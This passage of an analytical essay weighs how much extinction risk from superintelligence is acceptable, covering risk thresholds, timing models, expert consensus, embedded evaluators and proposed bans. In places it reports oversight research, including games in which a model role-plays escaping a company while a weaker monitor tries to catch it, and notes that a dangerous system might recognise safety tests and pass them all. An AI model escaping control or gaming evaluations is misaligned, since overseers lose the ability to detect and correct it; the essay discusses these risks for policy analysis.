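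Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, starts from a stricter limit for nuclear meltdowns, one in ten million a year. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that if this is acceptable for a meltdown, the limit for human extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he says European nuclear plants have to meet the one-in-ten-million limit. That is a thousand times stricter than the American limit, perhaps because the two refer to different kinds of accident.

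Russell's limit for extinction looks less extreme when expressed as an average number of deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, an annual one in 100 million chance of killing everyone averages 82 deaths a year, fewer than in many single plane crashes. In January 2026 he went further, telling Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero. Taken literally, that would forbid superintelligence forever. Russell believes that people could build it safely, so his other figures are probably closer to what he means.

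Estimates of the actual risk are far above any of these limits. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's looser limit. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times that limit.

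The "Compton constant" is an estimate of this kind. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of Engels's co-authors, uses the term for the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence, whereas Compton had in mind a limit on the risk from the atomic bomb. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate this probability, and PC Gamer reports that his own figure is 90%.

Engels and colleagues show how someone might start to calculate such a number. They had weaker AI models try to catch stronger ones in four games. In one, a model plays an AI system trying to escape from an imaginary company, and another plays the monitor. The researchers scored the players as chess federations do, so that a player 400 points behind wins about one time in 11. They then considered a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Every check has to work, so the chance of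 success is the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If three independent checks each work 80% of the time, all three work only 51% of the time. When the strongest model was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the best chain failed 48.3% of the time in a debate game and 90.6% in the escape game, which is close to Tegmark's 90%. Nobody knows which game is more like overseeing a real superintelligence, and Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

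### A calculation can be wrong

Nobody can run enough trials to show that a risk of extinction is below one in 100 million, so a developer would have to rely on an argument. Castle Bravo showed that experts' calculations can be badly wrong, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula that allows for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the real risk is

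P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

An argument may yield a risk estimate of one in a billion but have a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If the risk given such a flaw is one in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the original estimate.

A lower calculated risk would barely change the total in this example. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Replacing the one in a billion with his figure would still leave a total of one in a million.

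Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. For an AI system, the theory of how training works could be wrong, a developer could apply a correct theory to a training run it does not fit, or the program that does the sums could have a bug. Such errors are common even when people try hard to avoid them. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for about 1 to 2% of the drugs they give. By one estimate, biomedical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

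How much a flaw matters depends on what to expect if the argument fails. Few physicists would have expected the collider to destroy the Earth even if someone had found a mistake in the safety report. But someone who shares Hubinger's view would still expect at least a 10% risk from superintelligence if a safety argument turned out to be wrong. With a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the risk is then at least

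0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000, which is 10,000 times Russell's looser limit. To meet that limit with a single argument, a developer would need the chance of a serious flaw to be below one in ten million. A second argument would help if it were independent of the first, since both would be flawed only one time in a million. That would reduce the risk to about one in ten million, and a third independent argument could bring it below the limit. But arguments about the same system tend to share assumptions, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

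Doubt about arguments also weakens confident predictions of disaster. An argument might imply a 99% risk of extinction but have a 20% chance of being unsound. If the risk would be 10% in that case, the overall risk is about 81%. Ord and colleagues note this symmetry, although they focus mainly on very low estimates.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should act. One objection is that if small and unproven chances count, anyone could block any project by imagining a bad enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are very far from tiny. It adds that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

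### A simple calculation of when to build

Doing nothing about superintelligence has a price too. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might have saved many of them. An invented example shows how to weigh this against the risk. Let a safe superintelligence today be worth 1 and extinction be worth 0. If people build it after T years, the value is

1 − r·e^(−kT) − cT,

where r is the risk of extinction if they build today, k is the yearly rate at which waiting reduces that risk, and c is the yearly cost of delay.

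The current death toll gives a rough estimate of c. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved them all and nothing else mattered, c would be a little under 0.008. A year's delay would then have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to make up for that year's deaths. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses similar reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* to calculate that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves over eight million lives on average.

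At first each year of waiting removes a lot of risk, but later years remove less, while the cost stays the same. The best time to build is when the two are equal:

k·r·e^(−kT) = c, so T = (1/k)·ln(kr/c).

If this is negative, the best wait is zero. The table shows some results.

| Risk today (r) | Rate of learning (k) | Yearly cost (c) | Best wait | Risk when people build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 11.5 years | 2% |
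| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 3.5 years | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 18.3 years | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | None | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 19 years | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 75 years | 20% |

When waiting is worthwhile, the risk that remains at the best time to build is c/k, no matter how dangerous the system would be if built today. A more dangerous system only takes longer to reach that level.

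On this view, the acceptable risk depends on how much value each year of delay loses and how fast people learn. With k at 0.2, waiting until the risk fell to Russell's one in 100 million would take 84 years, and would be best only if a year's delay lost just two billionths of the total value. Someone who counts everyone who might live in the next million years could well think that a year's delay loses that little, but even they would have to consider other dangers. If nuclear war, pandemics and the like carried a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, which superintelligence would remove, c would be at least 0.001 and the best wait would be about 18 years.

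### How much can people learn without building?

The two sides disagree mainly about k. People who hold the iterative view think researchers learn little about powerful systems without building them, so a pause would mostly postpone the same risk. In the table, cutting k from 0.2 to 0.02 reduces the best wait from 11.5 years to zero. People who hold the understanding-first view expect to learn more from theory, small models and existing systems. They could accept the other side's figures for r and c and still want to wait a decade.

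MIRI expects the science to take several generations, which suggests a low k. It still favours a very long wait because it thinks extinction is almost certain if people build now. At a low k, the result depends heavily on r, as the last row of the table shows.

The value of k also depends on what a pause allows. If the pause covered only systems beyond a certain level, researchers could keep experimenting with today's models, and governments could fund much more of that work than companies do now. If people spent the pause arguing about when it should end, k might be close to zero.

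In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about a new technology's dangers over time, and that the damage is hard to undo in any industry that has adopted it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if no disaster has happened. If the possible damage rises in proportion to the benefits, a technology that could bring faster economic growth should spread more slowly.

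In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans instead assumes that regulators learn about harms by seeing people use the technology. Delay then postpones both the learning and the benefits, so faster adoption is usually better. His argument is strongest when people can withdraw a technology that turns out to be harmful. It therefore works well for a faulty hiring program but gives little support for building a system whose failure might be irreversible.

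### Bostrom's surgical patient

In 2003 Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might be unstoppable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, still thinks that the risk is substantial, but compares building one to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises their average remaining lifespan when

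(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares building now with never building. When Bostrom allows for waiting, his formula for the best delay is similar to the one above:

T = (1/k)·ln[r(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With r and k both at 0.2, the best wait is about three years, and the risk that remains is about 11%. If the risk today were 80%, the wait would be about ten years, with the same 11% at the end.

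This result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, so that a constant rate gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to only 0.76% of the population a year, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, the best wait rises from three years to about nine, and the remaining risk falls to about 3%. The true answer would be between the two, probably closer to nine years, because today's population would age only gradually during the wait.

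Bostrom tests several other assumptions. Caring less about the distant future favours longer waits, unless life after superintelligence would be so good that people are impatient for it to begin. Caring less about each extra year of an already long life also favours waiting. Neither changes his general finding that long delays make sense only when the risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate speed. A long delay is unnecessary if research is fast and gains little if it is very slow.

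In his model most relevant to this dispute, k changes over time. Researchers make moderate progress before the system exists, then very rapid progress for some weeks or months once they can study it directly. Progress stays fast for perhaps another year, then slows as they run out of easier problems. The best plan is often to build quickly and then pause for months to a few years before full release, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

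That plan is a version of the iterative view and has the same weak point. It depends on people keeping a system under control while they study it. In Yudkowsky's view, running a superintelligence in a laboratory may already be the first critical try. If so, the period when researchers learn fastest would begin only after the most dangerous moment.

### Money and extra years of life

The economist Charles Jones considers a slightly different choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). An AI system raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, but each year it runs carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, and people have to decide when to switch it off. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

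0.10 > 0.01 × v,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should stop when v reaches 10. Jones starts it at about 6, and it rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose.

How quickly v rises depends on how fast the benefit of extra income falls as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, v takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people are about 55 times richer, and there has been a one in three chance of extinction. If the benefit falls faster, at a rate economists also consider realistic, people should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

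Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk becomes much larger when Jones assumes that AI also reduces death rates. People who are already rich may have little use for more wealth, but most would still want a cure for their cancer. Much of the case for accepting a high risk therefore depends on medicine, and Russell questions whether medicine needs superintelligence. He told Handelsblatt that many of the promised benefits do not require AI with human-level general intelligence, citing the specialised systems that predict the shapes of proteins, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If narrower systems could cure most diseases, people would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing from another source could justify a much longer delay.

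### Is it fair to add up lives this way?

Unlike a patient who chooses surgery, a company that builds superintelligence accepts the risk for everyone, including people who have never heard of the company. Russell asked Whitworth what gives anyone the right to risk human extinction without asking the rest of us. Bostrom's calculation of what would raise the average lifespan can't settle who may decide to take that risk.

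People also differ greatly from the average. Someone of 85 with heart failure might reasonably accept a high risk for a chance of recovery, while a healthy child has decades to lose and can wait for better odds. Bostrom accepts that their interests conflict. He argues that if society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, it should build sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. A critic could answer that someone who dies at eight has lost more than someone who dies at 85. Bostrom also considers a related view, that a life of about seventy years is already full and more years add little. He finds that this view would lead to significantly longer waits, but he rejects it because he thinks people find old age unappealing mainly when it brings illness and loneliness.

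Another objection is that a 97% risk means almost certain death for everyone. Bostrom presents the figure only as the point where average lifespans stop rising, and he notes that few people would accept a coin flip between death and twice as many years. His adjustment for this caution comes from health economics and implies that the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power 0.74. Applied to fixed lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, this lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. If the power were 0.1, the limit would be about 30%. Researchers can ask patients how they would trade a few years of life against better health, but the answers are weak evidence of how anyone would value a thousand extra years.

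The most basic objection is that the calculation leaves out everyone who might live later. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if these people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the question that way too but set it aside, and that finding the best time overall would require considering other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström classes the paper as accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

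Bostrom's approach is closer to ordinary politics than this suggests. Governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and often give little to foreigners alive today. But many people who have never thought about distant generations would consider the end of humanity worse than the sum of eight billion deaths, because it would end everything they hoped to pass on. A calculation that counts only years of life also leaves this out.

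### If rivals do not wait

In all these models, one person or government chooses the date, but in practice several companies and at least two countries are competing. Suppose a company wants to wait 11.5 years, as in the first row of the table, but a rival three months behind will build as soon as it can. The company can use its three months to reduce the risk from 20% to 19% before the rival builds. Bostrom finds this kind of short pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself, but he wrote in early 2026 that no company had a lead of more than a few months.

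A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has a reason not to wait. If the risk is 15% when it builds first and 25% when a rival does, building first makes the world safer. But every company can believe it is the most careful, and they cannot all be right. A race also leaves each of them less time for safety work, so even the careful company's risk may rise above 15%.

Russell says the heads of the main AI companies understand this. According to Fortune (2026), he believes each wants to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. One of them told him that governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they would stop if everyone else agreed to.

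Gilman calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would do better by building first even if it knew that the others were waiting. With the figures in the first row of the table, waiting is worth about 0.93 to everyone and building now is worth 0.8, so a company would build while the others waited only if being first were worth more than 0.13 to it on the same scale. If Amodei and Hassabis mean what they say, being first is not worth that much to them, and they are racing because they cannot be sure that the others would wait if they did. An agreement to wait would then be easier to keep, because it would mainly need a reliable way to check that everyone was waiting. If a company valued being first more highly, the agreement would also need penalties.

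So competition is a good reason to doubt that one company can achieve much by waiting, but it is also a reason for all of them to accept the same limit. The limit would have to cover the total risk. If five companies each built a system with an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the combined chance would be

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

Bostrom describes many ways in which a joint pause could go wrong. Some countries might cheat, or move the work into secret military projects. Chips and methods might keep improving, so that AI advanced in a dangerous leap when the pause ended. In the worked example, k would then be negative, and waiting would increase the risk. A pause might also become permanent out of habit. He sees more promise in limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest data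 centres are idle.

Russell doubts that extra time is the right thing to agree on. In September 2026, Amodei had called for companies to control the pace of development. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell compared slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, and said that developers should have to meet fixed safety conditions before they release a system. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion. When he adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to launch soon if the tests keep going well and wait longer if they do not, rather than to fix a date in advance. But his model assumes that a system fails a test with a probability equal to its true risk, and a dangerous superintelligence that recognised the tests might pass every one.

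## Who should decide that enough is understood?

If a developer has to pass tests, write a safety case or keep the risk below a limit, someone must judge whether it has done so. *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, would leave that to scientists and the public. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

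The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, did not define either condition. To apply the first, someone would have to decide which experts count, what they must agree on and how to measure their agreement.

### What would experts have to agree on?

If the condition that superintelligence "will be done safely" is taken literally, experts would have to predict that it will be. A good alignment method would not be enough, because a company in a hurry might apply it badly. The experts would therefore have to judge companies and governments as well as the science, and someone who understands neural networks may know little about how companies behave under pressure. A narrower claim, for example that a certain method stops a certain kind of system from resisting shutdown, would be easier to check but would leave out other dangers.

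It is also unclear whose opinion should count. The people who build frontier models know the most about them, but many own shares in the companies they work for. Researchers who study AI risk may have chosen the field because they were already worried. A survey of all AI researchers would include many who have never worked on safety.

Climate researchers have measured agreement by counting papers. In 2013 a team led by John Cook read the abstracts of nearly 12,000 papers on climate change. About a third took a position on whether people were causing global warming, and 97% of those said people were. Cook's team could reasonably set aside the rest, because scientists rarely restate what their field takes for granted. The same method would not work for superintelligence, because most AI papers are about something else and don't mention it.

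Counting experts can also hide a large risk. Suppose 90 out of 100 experts put the chance of extinction at one in 1,000, and the other ten put it at 50%. Most people would call 90% a broad consensus. But if all 100 are equally likely to be right, the risk is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%, nearly all of it from the ten who disagree. A panel would therefore have to find out why they disagree, and not just how many of them there are.

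### How far apart are they now?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

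The answers depended on how the question was worded. One group estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%, even though the second outcome is only one way the first could happen and so can't be more likely. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers disagree, but weak evidence of the size of the risk.

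Well-known figures in the field are just as divided. Max Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at 90%, and Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. They are not all estimating the same event, which is another reason a panel would need to define the question first. A researcher who put the risk at 2% might still not consider superintelligence safe, since 2% is far above any limit Russell would accept.

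### What an IPCC for AI could do

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess what scientists know about the climate. Its authors review published research and rate the strength of the evidence separately from how far experts agree. They also use fixed terms for probabilities, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. They judged it "likely" in 2001, and "very likely" in 2007, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2013 they judged it "extremely likely" that people were the main cause, and by 2021 they called it "unequivocal" that people had warmed the planet. Government delegates approve each summary line by line, which makes it harder for governments to reject the findings later.

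AI has the beginnings of something similar. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose first edition came out in January 2025, and that August the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Such a panel could set the exact question, publish experts' reasons for disagreeing and show whether they were moving toward agreement.

However, the IPCC was studying a change that was already happening, and had more measurements of it each decade. Nobody can measure a superintelligence before it exists, so an AI panel would have to judge a theory, or evidence from weaker systems. The IPCC also takes at least five years to complete a full assessment. If the length of task AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double 15 times in five years. The delay would matter less under a prohibition, which would slow AI progress while the panel worked.

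### Why ask the public?

Even a perfect panel of experts could only say how large the risk is. Experts have no special authority on whether to accept it, because that depends on how people value their own lives, their descendants and the cures they might gain. The risk would also fall on everyone. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Institute's announcement of the Statement, Bengio calls for the public to have a much stronger say.

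The Institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have based this on the 5% who supported unregulated development, but the other 95% would include people who were unsure and people who would accept a race with some rules. The poll also came from a group campaigning for the prohibition, and it covered only one country, although a superintelligence would affect every country.

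The public and the experts may disagree. In a 2015 survey by the Pew Research Center, 88% of scientists said that genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. Under the Statement, that gap would have been enough to keep a ban in place. People who were promised a cure for cancer could also support a system that most experts thought was dangerous. Requiring approval from both groups protects against that, but gives each group a veto.

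### Objections to the two conditions

One objection is that nobody could ever meet the conditions. If Roman Yampolskiy is right that people can never control a superintelligence, experts should never agree that control is possible, and a permanent ban would be the correct result. The objection is stronger if superintelligence could be safe but a determined minority would never accept the evidence. The Statement requires only a "broad" consensus, which allows some dissent, but it doesn't specify how much.

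This vagueness has already led supporters to read the Statement differently. Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban, cites the Statement as support for one in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

Vague standards can become precise, though. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required drug companies to provide "substantial evidence" that their products worked. The Food and Drug Administration later spelled out what a good trial needed, such as a proper comparison group. It could do this because researchers already knew how to run such trials. No comparable method exists for testing a superintelligence, so officials would have to wait for researchers to develop one.

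A third objection is that the idea rests on a mistaken picture of the danger. A writer with decades of experience in computing, replying in the magazine Persuasion to an article by Miotti, argued that intelligence is not one measurable quantity, so it means little to say that a machine's will exceed ours. The writer also thinks that self-improvement would level off, as nearly all processes do, and that AI is more likely to protect people from pandemics or asteroids than to destroy them. The writer believes governments should set standards for powerful systems, but that a ban could deprive people of tools they need.

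The point about intelligence is a real problem for anyone writing a legal definition. But a system could be dangerous because it is very good at hacking and persuasion, whatever its general intelligence. The writer is also reassured that people can read what chatbots are thinking, but Jakub Pachocki expects to rely on that less and less. If the danger is imaginary, experts may eventually agree that superintelligence is safe, but people would miss out on the benefits until then.

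### Companies as their own judges

At present, AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether they understand enough. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training whenever it could not meet the safety standards it had set for more powerful models. It rewrote the policy containing this promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

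Under the old policy, the decision depended on whether the safeguards were ready, but now it also depends on how close competitors are, which has nothing to do with how well anyone understands the model. A promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little assurance. Anthropic can reply that stopping alone would achieve little in a race, but that was also true in 2023, under the old policy.

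According to the Free Press Journal, Sam Altman has a different criticism of such policies, which is that they focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to what happens during development. He wants companies to write safety cases for training instead, and to start without waiting for a law. He also says pacing AI development does not mean stopping it.

Letting developers judge their own models can work, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers also know things about their models that nobody else does. But the same people then decide what the standard is, whether the model meets it, and what to tell the public.

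### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei doesn't think companies should be the only judges. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of computing power. They would look at four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Governments could then block a model's release. The proposal is much stricter than any current rule in the United States, but blocking a release would come too late to prevent harm done during training or internal use.

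"We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". These "embedded" evaluators could see how a company trains a model, whereas outside testers had usually seen only the finished model.

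Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

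The companies and evaluators also argued about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before can decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes only confidential information.

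OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research will look for signs that models might work against their developers. METR will study misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

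This is more access than outsiders had before, but less than an employee has. None of the assessors can read the company's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. Apollo may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused. OpenAI says that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

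Better access would not solve every problem. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from test results. Even a completely independent evaluator may not know whether a model is safe. And if one of the four finds something alarming, OpenAI still decides what to do about it.

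### Bills, laws and an accord

Governments could take that decision away from the companies. On 8 September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI wrote the bill, and its earlier draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, shows how the ban might work.

The draft defines a superintelligence by what it can do, which avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. It is an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly tried to develop one could go to prison for life. Trying to build AI that does AI research largely on its own would also be a crime, so in practice the ban would apply well before superintelligence.

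Under the draft, ministers would have to set precautions that keep developers away from dangerous abilities such as hacking, and give Parliament evidence that these precautions are adequate. This evidence would resemble a safety case, except that the government would write it, and it would have to show that developers will not get close to superintelligence. A company accused of deliberately developing superintelligence could not use its safety policy as a defence. The draft sets no test for ending the ban, although Parliament could always repeal it.

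More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It is considering narrower measures on national security. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says the bill will next be debated on 13 November but is unlikely to get much further without government support. A year earlier, a minister had told the House of Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence. Irving sees the same uncertainty as a reason to pause.

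In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence in September. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. The department would therefore decide the test for approval, but only for systems below superintelligence. Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill faces long odds in Congress.

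The bill's definition of superintelligence could cause trouble. The Associated Press describes it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. But MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that, according to a summary of the bill, the definition also covers systems that merely match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say that today's frontier models already meet that standard.

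Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, which Anthropic helped pass in early 2026. An audit can show that a company followed its safety procedures without showing that they were good enough. Amodei groups SB 315 with laws he supported in California and New York to make AI companies more transparent by requiring them to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. He now thinks transparency is no longer enough.

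The White House accord of 29 September is weaker still. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is in effect, but it is voluntary and sets no level of safety that a company must reach before continuing. It has had some influence, since OpenAI says its new assessments support the commitments it made in the accord.

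### How a ban could end

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, describe an international ban that could be lifted. Training that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total would be illegal, and training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

That limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The limit substitutes for that knowledge and, unlike "superintelligence", can be checked by inspectors.

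To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run, governments would allow more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, only in monitored buildings. At half their top speed, 16 of these chips would take about two years to reach the limit, so a small hidden group could not easily break it. But each year, better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third. After three years, a legal training run could match one that now takes 27 times as many operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

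Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that the United States and China would lead through a council open to other powerful countries. They suggest that the council might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had solved problems successfully for years and had an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Countries would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the system. The proposal doesn't include public support among these conditions, although leaders could add it.

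These conditions are more specific than the Statement's, but researchers would have to establish their record of success on systems weaker than the one they wanted to build. Buck Shlegeris might accept such a record if the methods kept working as systems improved. Eliezer Yudkowsky would ask what would be different the first time a system was capable of taking over. A council could decide which of them to believe, but its decision would not show who was right.
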